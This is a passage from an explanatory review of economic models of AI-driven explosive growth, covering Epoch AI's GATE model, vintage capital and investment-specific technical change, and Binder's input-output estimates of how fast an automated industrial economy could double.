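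The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and treats depreciation as small. Epoch AI's later modelling assumes that 30 percent of AI chips wear out each year, which would cancel roughly three quarters of the growth at that price. The growth would return if AI workers cost less than half as much. On this argument, cheap AI labour could bring explosive growth with existing technology, but only if abundant labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

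The third argument is that if AI took over many tasks within a few years, output could jump to a much higher level, and growth would be explosive during the jump. After weighing these arguments against regulation, bottlenecks and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100.

### What broad automation is worth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a more direct comparison in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. They start with past growth in US output per hour of work, which averaged about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) accounted for 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research added about as much, so research explains only about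 a fifth of the growth. Increases in capital per worker explain around half, and better management, practical experience and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

A 1 percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but argue that the same technology would be worth more in the rest of the economy.

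Research's share of one fifth depends partly on the accounting method. Crediting research with the investment it leads to, as Jones does for technology in his own breakdown, would raise its share to about a third. Ordinary work would still have the larger share, but by a smaller margin than the original comparison implies. Past shares are also a weak guide to a world in which research effort grows many times faster than before.

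Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The other eight involved handling samples, operating equipment or directing long projects. They reasoned that an AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs.

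Critics reply that medical research is a poor guide to AI research, which takes place mostly on computers. Its workers are expensive, few regulations apply to it, and a failed experiment usually does little harm. AI companies also know this work better than any other and have good records of it. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that found that, of 11 groups of occupations, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Critics also argue that GDP poorly measures some of what research produces. A cure for cancer, for example, could be worth far more to people than it adds to GDP.

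The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ordinary work makes up far more of the economy than research, so automating it should eventually add more to output. But AI research may still be automated first, and that could determine when other work is automated.

### GATE: from computing power to output

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations start with AI that can already do human work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) also models the transition to that point. Anyone can run the model online with their own assumptions.

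It describes a loop that starts with investment in AI chips and in research on chips and software. This investment increases "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. Some of this compute trains AI systems, and more training enables AI to do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs the trained systems as digital workers, which produce output together with people and ordinary capital. Part of the output pays for more investment. As AI takes over the last tasks, labour becomes something that people can build, and the economy comes to behave like an AK model.

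Under the default settings, full automation requires 10^36.5 operations of training, adjusted for software efficiency, which is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise about six orders of magnitude below that point, and each tenfold increase in training then adds about 15 percentage points. These numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI's own range for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

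GATE includes adjustment costs, which make fast investment more expensive because suppliers need time to expand. Adding 10 percent to the stock of ordinary capital in one year costs 5 percent more than it would without adjustment costs, and doubling the stock costs 50 percent more. Adjustment costs are much steeper for chips, since chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. Doubling the chip stock in a year costs ten times as much as it would without adjustment costs.

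Growth during automation nevertheless reaches 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year, and most tasks become automatable within two decades. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI does somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

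This is surprising in a model where tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. The burst of automation in Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument explains it. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks and the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks, total effective labour would be about 2.5 times what it is in an economy where people do everything. Over five years, that is an increase of 20 percent a year. If nobody could change tasks, the multiple would be 1.7, or about 12 percent a year. Growth from this source stops unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

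Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version, which assumed that displaced workers couldn't move to other work, that investors gave even odds that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, and that AI developers undervalued their research because others would share the benefits. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI did 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

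Some of the default results are hard to believe. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than a hundred times the documentation's estimate of what major AI companies spent in 2024. The model also gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The results are this high partly because, in the standard version, a single planner makes every decision and knows in advance that full automation will work.

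The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists omissions that bias the results in both directions. Growth may be too slow in the model because technology outside AI never improves, which rules out hyperbolic growth from general research. It may be too fast because software can do physical tasks without robots and AI training never runs short of data. The missing robots matter most for the case about production, since GATE can't be used to estimate how quickly factories could replace manual workers. Epoch AI also warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions near full automation and after it. For example, all training stops in the model once AI can do every human task, although better AI might do valuable things that no person can.

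### Does growth depend on an exponent of exactly one?

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks these models produce explosive growth too easily. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he objects that the AK model works only on a "knife edge", with the exponent on capital at exactly one. If the exponent is even slightly lower, returns diminish and growth from investment eventually stops. If it is higher, growth keeps accelerating and output heads to infinity. Economists have little evidence about the exponent's value in an economy without workers.

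Hammond is right about the very long run, but the knife edge matters much less over a few decades. The table below starts with capital growing by 30 percent a year and depreciating by 5 percent. It shows the growth rate that remains after the capital stock has multiplied, assuming technology does not improve.

| Exponent on capital | After capital grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
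| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 9% | 4% |

With an exponent of 0.95, which corresponds to a 5 percent share for land, growth is still 20 percent a year after a thousandfold expansion. At 0.8, growth slows much sooner, but still only after an unprecedented expansion. The objection would therefore rule out a long period of very fast growth only if the exponent were well below one.

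Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one part of the economy imply increasing returns for the whole. A pizzeria might produce more cheaply as it grows, but customers will tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with hamburgers. He expects the return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu hold at 0.32, to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. These points weaken the case for accelerating growth more than they weaken the AK model, which needs only constant returns. If a second copy of the whole economy produced as much as the first, growth could be fast even if the return to research were zero.

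Hammond uses Qatar to show that extra workers bring diminishing returns, since an almost unlimited supply of migrants there has made each one's contribution very small. But that can happen when the number of workers grows faster than the supply of everything they work with. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants and find that, with constant returns, wages recover once investment has given the larger workforce enough capital. The question for AI is again whether factories, equipment and energy can keep up with the supply of AI workers.

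Hammond argues more broadly that rich countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions. Migrants from poor countries close 40 percent or more of the wage gap with Americans almost as soon as they arrive, which education and other personal skills can't explain. This is good evidence against the idea that adding inputs makes any country rich. It is weaker evidence about AI workers, because companies could add them in countries that already have the best technology and institutions. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year.

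### The comparison with land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of an economy escaping its main bottleneck. Before it, people depended on land for food and most of their fuel. When the population grew, each person had less land to work, and wages fell. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated how this changed in England. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population shrank. Between 1750 and 1800, the population grew by around 45 percent. In medieval times that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but this time wages held steady. Over the next 60 years, they rose more than they had in the previous 200.

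Land rents stayed nearly flat while population and capital grew quickly. If land had remained as essential as before, its growing scarcity should have made rents rise sharply. Rents probably stayed flat because steam engines ran on coal, and mining coal takes far less land than growing wood or animal feed. AI could similarly free the economy from its dependence on labour, and growth could speed up even if technology improved no faster in other ways.

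The comparison supports the idea that growth can jump when a bottleneck disappears, but not a particular growth rate. World growth rose to only a little over 2 percent a year after the Industrial Revolution, partly because output still depended on human labour. An economy that no longer needed labour might likewise run into limits on energy, minerals or land.

Labour also has many more uses than farmland did. Coal could replace land as a source of heat and power, whereas AI would have to replace people in jobs as different as nursing, plumbing and chip design. Workers' share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, though it should have if machines were already making labour inessential. The industries that make machines are the most useful place to look for an early sign, because the loop can start there while people still do most other work. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence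 of such a change so far in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

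## The case that new technology arrives only in new machines

A loop in which machines build more machines can run on existing designs, but a better design raises output only after someone builds machines that use it. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, this step is unnecessary because better technology raises the output of every machine at once, old or new. By 1960 Solow was criticising the assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). He argued that many or most inventions have no effect until a firm buys equipment that contains them.

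If Solow was right, even very fast research would raise output only as fast as firms replaced or expanded their equipment. But under the same theory, inventions can also raise growth by making equipment cheaper to build, so that the same investment adds more capacity.

### Vintage capital

Solow's alternative was a vintage capital model, in which equipment keeps the technology of the year when someone built it. Greenwood and Jovanovic write the central equation as

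yearly change in K = q × I − δK

Here I is investment, the output set aside to buy new equipment, and q is the productive capacity that each unit of investment buys. K is the total capacity of the capital stock, so one new machine may count for as much as two old ones. As before, δ is the share of capacity that wears out each year. It excludes obsolescence, because a computer that loses most of its resale value when a better one comes out can still do as much work.

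A rise in q affects only capacity added afterward, so if investment stopped, further increases in q would have no effect. Economists call a rise in q "investment-specific" technical progress.

Fisher points out in *The new view of growth and business cycles* that q can rise in two ways. Engineers can design a machine that produces more, or find a way to build the same machine with less labour and equipment. Both have the same effect on the economy, so AI could raise q as much by automating a robot factory as by designing a better robot.

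### How long the delay lasts

Suppose a new type of machine costs the same as the old one but is twice as productive. Firms replace a tenth of their machines each year, regardless of age. Average machine productivity is up about 10 percent after one year and 39 percent after five. Disembodied progress, such as a free software update that doubled the output of every machine, would raise average productivity by the full 100 percent at once.

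If firms replace a share d of their machines each year, the fraction of the full gain they have after t years is 1 − e^(−dt). The table applies this formula to equipment with different lifetimes.

| Equipment | Replaced each year | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, at the rate Epoch AI assumes | 30% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| US equipment in general | 12.4% | 12% | 46% | 71% |
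| The example above | 10% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Buildings that last 40 years | 2.5% | 2% | 12% | 22% |

Better chips would therefore spread through the existing stock within a few years, while better buildings would take decades.

New machines spread faster when the capital stock is growing, because all the additions use the latest technology. If the stock in the example also grew by 20 percent a year, average productivity would rise 78 percent in five years instead of 39. Electricity fits this pattern. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite research on American manufacturing in the early 1900s, when fast-growing industries such as tobacco and fabricated metal tended to adopt electricity first. In other industries, durable plants powered by water and steam slowed the change. An AI takeoff driven by rapid investment would shorten the delay in the same way.

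Firms can also scrap old machines early, but they often have good reason to wait. They have already paid for the old machine, so a new one has to be good enough to justify its full price. Firms also can't all upgrade at once, because the economy can produce only so much equipment in a year.

When technology improves continually, the delay in installing new machines affects the level of productivity more than its long-run growth rate. If new machines get 4 percent better each year and firms replace a tenth of their stock each year, the newest machines settle at about 40 percent more productive than the average one, and the average then also improves by 4 percent a year. If AI research raised the improvement in new machines to 30 percent a year, the average machine would be improving by about 8 percent a year after one year, 16 percent after three years, 22 percent after five and 29 percent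 after ten. The need to install new equipment would postpone the acceleration by several years but not prevent it.

Past inventions have often spread more slowly than these calculations imply. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 265 innovations that took an average of 41 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. In the United States, diesel locomotives took 12 years and steam locomotives took 54. Some firms hadn't heard of a new technology, some couldn't find workers who knew how to use it, and others waited to learn from early buyers.

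Learning to use new equipment also takes time. A study of 2,000 American firms found that learning raises a factory's productivity by 15 percent over its first 14 years. Hornstein and Krusell (1996), in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, argue that when machines start to improve faster, productivity can at first look worse because firms move more of their resources to equipment they don't yet know how to use well. Official statistics may also miss improvements in the quality of what the new equipment produces, especially in services. Hornstein and Krusell call their results suggestive because the size of the slowdown depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

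Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated the arrival of information technology as a rise in the growth of q from 3.5 to 5 percent a year. Labour productivity fell below its old path and took about thirty years to catch up, or about twenty if learning had no cost. These simulations assume that people do the learning. AI might shorten the delay by training staff or running the equipment itself. Even so, a few years of disappointing productivity figures would not be strong evidence that the technology had failed.

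### Measuring q from prices

Nobody can observe q directly, so economists infer it from prices. If equipment makers improve faster than producers of food, clothing and other consumer goods, equipment becomes cheaper relative to those goods. In a competitive market, q equals 1/p, where p is the price of new equipment relative to consumer goods.

The price must be adjusted for quality. Cummins and Violante (2002), in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, give the example of a computer that costs the same as one did five years ago but has ten times the computing power. Its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 90 percent.

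Fisher reports that American business equipment became cheaper in this sense in almost every year from the end of the 1950s to 1998. Disembodied progress makes all kinds of goods easier to produce, so if it had been the main source of growth, equipment should not have become so much cheaper than everything else.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used this idea to separate the two kinds of progress in the United States after the Second World War. They concluded that investment-specific progress accounts for "the major part of growth". Greenwood and Jovanovic repeat the exercise with a formula for long-run growth at a constant amount of labour:

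growth from better equipment = (equipment's share of income / labour's share) × growth rate of q

Equipment earns 17 percent of income, buildings and other structures 13 percent, and labour 70 percent. The quality-adjusted price of equipment implies that q grew by 4 percent a year. Better equipment therefore contributed 0.17 / 0.70 × 4, or nearly 1 percentage point of growth a year. Disembodied technology improved by 0.38 percent a year and contributed about half a point. By this calculation, better equipment accounts for 63 percent of growth. Gort, Greenwood and Rupert (1999), in *How much of economic growth is fueled by investment-specific technological progress?*, also include better structures, and attribute more than half of US growth to improvements in capital.

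Cummins and Violante extended the price data to 2000 and covered 24 types of equipment and software. They also found that quality improved by 4 percent a year after the war, rising to more than 6 percent in the 1990s. Better equipment explains about 20 percent of postwar growth in standard growth accounting, but 60 percent of the growth in labour productivity in a model like that of Greenwood and colleagues. The estimates differ partly because the model also credits better equipment with the extra investment it encourages. Estimates of research's contribution to growth vary for the same reason.

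Cummins and Violante's data also show that the productivity gap between the best equipment and the average grew from 15 percent in 1975 to 40 percent in 2000. It widened by 5 percentage points in the 1990s even though firms were investing heavily. Firms could therefore have gained a lot from equipment that was already on sale, without any new inventions.

These results support the claim that much technical progress arrives in new machines, but not the stronger claim that all of it does. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe an American cotton mill, Lawrence no. 2, that added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Its output per hour still rose by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly 60 percent in total, apparently because workers and managers got better at running the mill. The price method also depends on reasonably competitive markets and on difficult adjustments for quality. Cummins and Violante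 had to estimate many of the adjustments for years after 1983 from earlier patterns.

None of the economists behind these measurements was writing about AI. They were explaining past growth, and most of them were working before 2003.

### Uzawa's theorem

Long-run growth has been steady, which is hard to explain if progress mostly improves machines. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that output and capital can grow at the same constant rate only if technical progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers. Better machines seem to have the effect of multiplying capital instead.

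The problem disappears if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, because multiplying capital then has the same effect as multiplying labour by a smaller amount. The growth-accounting formula above assumes an elasticity of one. With an elasticity below one, steadily improving machines would become so plentiful relative to workers that capital's share of income would fall towards zero, which has not happened.

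Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, solve the puzzle by separating two kinds of innovation. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Jones who estimated β.) Machines can become more productive at the tasks they already do, or they can take over tasks from people. If the elasticity is below one, more productive machines reduce capital's share of income, while automation raises it. If these effects balance, growth is steady and capital's share stays constant, even though all the progress is in machines.

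A numerical example shows how they can balance. With an elasticity of one half between tasks,

capital's income / labour's income = [f / (1−f)]² / M

where f is the share of tasks that machines do, and M is the amount of capital per worker multiplied by its productivity. Suppose machines do half the tasks and M is 2. Capital's income is then half of labour's, so capital receives a third of the total.

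If machines become 1.78 times as productive and the capital stock grows 2.25-fold, with the same number of workers, M quadruples. If machines still do only half the tasks, output rises by just a third, and capital's share falls from 33 to 11 percent. But if they take over more tasks, so that they do two thirds of the total, capital's share returns to 33 percent and output rises 2.25-fold, as much as the capital stock. The workers now concentrate on a third of the tasks instead of half, which has the same effect as having 2.25 times as many of them, so automation provides the kind of progress that Uzawa's theorem requires.

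Jones and Liu say that their framework can also help explain why enormous progress in computing has had a limited effect on the whole economy. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a machine that becomes much cheaper but does few tasks soon accounts for very little spending, and further improvements hardly matter. Suppose computing makes up 2 percent of all costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Making computing ten times cheaper would raise output by 2.8 percent, making it a thousand times cheaper would raise output by 4.0 percent, and making it free would raise output by 4.1 percent. Computers can have a larger effect only by taking over more tasks.

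Jones and Liu developed their model to explain growth in general, with computers and robots among the examples, not to forecast AI's effects. It still suggests that AI's effect on output would soon fade if AI only made computers better at what they already do. But if AI took over human tasks faster than machines improved at their existing ones, capital's share would rise, and the economy would move towards one in which labour no longer limits growth.

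### How better machines can speed up growth

In an economy that still needs workers, a one-off improvement in equipment has a limited effect. With a fixed workforce and a capital share of a third, doubling q eventually raises output by 41 percent, after which growth stops. Doubling the investment rate in Solow's model has the same effect.

In an economy with no labour limit, doubling q permanently raises the growth rate. Adding q to the AK formula gives

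growth rate = s × q × A − δ

In the earlier example, where capital is worth three years of output and people save 25 percent, growth is 3.3 percent a year when q is 1 and 11.7 percent when q is 2. Growth more than triples because wear still takes the same 5 percent of capital. To reach 30 percent growth, q would have to be 4.2.

Disembodied progress would have almost the same effect. Doubling A also raises growth to 11.7 percent, but it doubles output immediately. An economy that has to build new equipment would reach the same level of output about six years later and would then grow just as fast. Embodiment therefore slows an automated economy much less than one in which each wave of new machines brings only a limited gain.

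If q kept improving at its postwar rate of 4 percent a year, growth in the example would rise from 3.3 to 11.7 percent after about 18 years and to 28 percent after about 35. This assumes that every kind of capital improves as fast as equipment has. But Fisher finds that the prices of buildings and other structures have changed much less than equipment prices and have not fallen consistently.

That difference could hold growth back considerably. If buildings and equipment each make up half the cost of new capacity and are used in fixed proportions, halving the cost of equipment raises growth to only 6.1 percent. Even free equipment would raise it to no more than 11.7 percent, unless buildings also became cheaper.

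### Is there a limit to how productive new machines can be?

An engineer who builds AI systems argues in the online post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* that physical capital need not grow slowly. The engineer attributes its slow growth in the past to the technology people used to make it, and writes that "economics does not place any theoretical limit" on how productive new capital goods can be. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest, but better ways of producing machines could allow faster growth.

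The post gives two reasons why capital could become much cheaper. First, as people grow richer, more of their spending on physical goods goes to complex, valuable products such as chips and medical devices, whose production may be limited more by design and coordination than by the quantity of material. Second, much of the cost of these products comes from skilled labour. A hospital MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, largely because its magnet requires specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers, so each must spread the cost of its skilled workers over a few sales. If AI did that work cheaply, prices could fall at every stage of the supply chain.

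Under the formula for q, if labour at all stages made up 60 percent of the cost of capital goods and became free, q would rise to 2.5 and growth in the example would be about 16 percent a year. If labour made up 80 percent, q would rise to 5 and growth to about 37 percent. These figures are too high for any real economy, because AI and robots also need chips, equipment and power. The engineer, who is not an economist, relied on an AI model to break down the cost of the scanner and doesn't trust the precise figures. The argument shows that slow capital growth in the past doesn't prove it must stay slow, but it gives little evidence about how far costs would fall.

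Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), who do write about AI, argue in *Hardware and Software* that physics also limits how far the energy efficiency of machines can improve. They think industry has already used up most of the gains from making vehicles and machinery move faster. The energy needed for a computation has halved about every 18 months for 60 years, but it has a theoretical minimum, and practical problems have already slowed the shrinking of chips. The number of useful ideas and algorithms has no similar limit. Cheaper production could still raise q a great deal, even if energy efficiency stops improving.

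### Which AI gains can use existing equipment?

Growiec and colleagues offer a way to tell which improvements have to wait for new machines. Instead of dividing production into capital and labour, they divide it into hardware, which carries out physical actions, and software, which provides the instructions:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware includes human muscles, machines and computers. Software includes human thinking and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but production needs both hardware and software.

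A better program costs almost nothing to copy and can run on every computer that supports it. A more efficient AI model can do more work on the same chips, and better instructions can cut delays in an existing factory or improve the routes of trucks already on the road. New control software can make an installed robot more useful if its sensors and motors are good enough. Firms can get these gains without replacing their equipment, although staff may need time to adopt them.

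Other gains, such as a faster chip, a stronger robot arm or a more efficient turbine, require investment. So does running more copies of an AI than existing computers can hold. Many improvements require investment for some machines but not others. For example, driving software can spread quickly among vehicles that already have the right cameras and computers, but older trucks would need new parts or have to be replaced.

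The software feedback loop can therefore run for a time on installed chips, as the case for automated research assumes. But better software cannot raise output without limit while hardware stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is one half and hardware accounts for half of all income, unlimited improvement in software could only double output. With a lower elasticity, the gain would be smaller.

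Growiec and colleagues still expect AI to make economic growth about ten times as fast. As programs take over human thinking, the supply of software comes to depend on computing power instead of the number of people. In their main scenario, AI eventually automates all production, and accumulating hardware, especially computers, is enough to sustain growth. Much of AI's early benefit could therefore come through existing equipment, but the long-run growth rate would depend on how fast the economy could build more.

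## How fast an automated industrial economy could copy itself

The physical growth of an economy without workers depends on how quickly its factories, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder estimates this rate from US government statistics. Binder trained as a physicist and is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He finds that if robots and AI replaced every worker and each industry otherwise kept its present methods, output could double in about a year. The figures here come from his May 2026 revision, which made the costs of robots and computing more realistic and lowered the estimated growth somewhat.

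### An economy with two industries

In a simple example economy, one industry makes machines, another makes materials, and neither needs workers. Each new machine takes 0.3 units of materials. The machine industry needs a stock of 1 machine for every machine it makes per year, and the materials industry needs a stock of 2 machines for every unit of materials it makes per year.

To make 100 machines a year, the machine industry needs 100 machines and 30 units of materials. Producing those materials takes another 60 machines. The economy has 160 machines and adds 100 a year, so it grows at a continuous rate of 100/160, or 0.625 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years.

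If 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, 8 of the 100 new ones are replacements and the growth rate falls to 0.575.

Now suppose that nothing wears out but each new machine takes half a year to install. The machines that start work today left the factory when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate has to satisfy

g = 0.625 × e^(−0.5g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.49 a year, which means the economy doubles every 1.4 years. A delay reduces growth by a larger fraction when growth is faster. If every machine worked twice as many hours, growth would be 1.25 a year without the half-year delay and 0.83 with it. That is a reduction of a third, compared with about a fifth at the original hours.

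Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between making more machines and producing material. Growing at 0.625 a year requires 100 of the 160 machines to make machines. If only 32 do, growth starts at 0.2 a year, however much material the other 128 produce.

### From two industries to 398

An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it can expand by reinvesting everything. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find it in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). His starting point was that goods come not only from natural resources but "in the first place from each other".

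The data come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. Binder recounts in AI Frontiers that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

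With hundreds of industries, the bookkeeping from the example needs matrices. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, then

x = Ux + Dx + gBx

Here Ux is what industries use up, such as the steel that goes into cars, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. B is the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output, so gBx is what all industries must add in order to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to consumers or to other countries. Rearranging gives

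(I − U − D)^(−1) B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The matrix in front of x traces the capital requirements back through the whole supply chain. In steady growth, multiplying by this matrix must change the size of every industry by the same factor. Mathematicians call such a mix of industries an eigenvector and the factor its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which no industry has negative output, and the growth rate is one divided by that eigenvalue. In the example with two industries, the largest eigenvalue is 1.6, which again gives 0.625.

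To account for construction lags, Binder multiplies the capital requirement by e^(g × lag), where g is the growth rate. Because g then appears on both sides of the equation, a computer finds it by repeated guessing.

Binder applies this method to US data for 2017 with 398 sectors. Official figures for capital cover only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each sector the capital requirement of the larger industry it belongs to. The capital totals about $34 trillion, which includes $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities but leaves out housing, since houses don't help to build factories.

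### Growth rates as costs are added

The results depend heavily on how many hours a week factories run. Binder considers four levels of plant use. The lowest is current practice. At "full" use, no machines sit idle during the shifts that plants already staff. At "emergency" use, plants run day and night as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The highest is a theoretical maximum, with every plant running 168 hours a week. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two.

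The table gives continuous growth rates per year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Current use | Full use | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
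| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

These rates assume that the economy reinvests all its output. With half of it reinvested, Binder gets a doubling time of about 20 months.

The first figure, 0.61, is close to the growth of an AK economy whose capital is worth a year and a half of output and whose people save everything. The real US economy has the same factories but grows at about 2 percent because, Binder explains, people consume about four fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them.

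Official depreciation figures are based on a machine's age and don't account for how heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. Neither correction would change the overall result.

The US rate is not unusual. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries gives 0.54 for the United States and a range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving aside Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable. Forethought used other approaches to tentatively estimate how fast robots could copy themselves with current physical technology, and also got a doubling time of around a year.

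### What it costs to replace a worker

Binder prices the body of a mass-produced humanoid robot at $30,000. Most existing ones cost far more, but they are made in small numbers, and their parts resemble those of a car. A robot that works almost around the clock replaces about four people. Its computing is done in a data centre, where $425,000 of servers, buildings and power equipment is enough to replace about 130 workers. The body and computing together come to roughly $11,000 of capital for each manual worker replaced, compared with $70,000 a year to employ that worker, so replacing workers lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency use.

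If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency use falls by more than 40 percent, to 0.46 per year, though the economy would still double every year and a half. Binder, by contrast, writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly.

Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. He accepts that growth could slow severely if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

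### Poorer ores and scarcer fuel

Miners generally take the best deposits first, so a larger economy has to dig deeper or process more rock. Binder represents this by raising the capital that mining industries need per unit of output. The table shows how this changes the rate of 0.79 at emergency use.

| Industry affected | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
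| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron and other metal ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Copper is the most limiting of the metals that industry uses in bulk. Mined ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is 0.5 percent today, and each halving doubles the rock that companies must process per tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again. Binder estimates that mining would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. In that larger economy, the remaining ore would be close to 0.1 percent copper. Below that level, most of the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy.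 Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though the parts would be larger. Steel matters more to the growing economy than copper, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder expects poorer metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a much bigger problem because people burn most of it. They have extracted about half of the recoverable total, and 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder attributes about 500 billion of the barrels used so far to building the present capital stock. Building an economy twice as large would take another 700 to 1,000 billion, including fuel burned during the expansion, and one five times as large would take more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight or ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

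An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would reach these limits quickly. It would be ten times as large after four years and would move through several columns of the table within a decade.

Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. The rates below are for emergency use and don't account for construction lags. The comparable rate for today's fuels is 0.79.

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
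|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A reader pointed out, and Binder accepted, that four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through the night. Factories could shut down at sunset, but they would then lose much of the gain from running around the clock.

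This makes the third row of the main results look too favourable. Binder doubles mining's capital needs to account for the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores. That doubling gives a growth rate of 0.70, whereas modelling the switch directly gives 0.45 to 0.50 for solar with batteries or nuclear power at 2030 costs. With the same construction lags as in the main results, those rates would fall to roughly 0.40 to 0.44, and the economy would double every 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of every 1.2.

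The estimates for ores, fuels and electricity come from appendices that Binder wrote with heavy help from AI and calls less polished than the rest. They are good enough to show that energy matters far more than metals, but the exact rates are less reliable.

### Waiting for buildings and equipment

A factory under construction ties up steel, concrete and machinery without producing anything. At normal growth rates, little growth is lost this way. But if the economy doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for two years could otherwise have more than quadrupled.

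The main results assume an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. A six-month wait therefore means a building takes a year to construct. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months.

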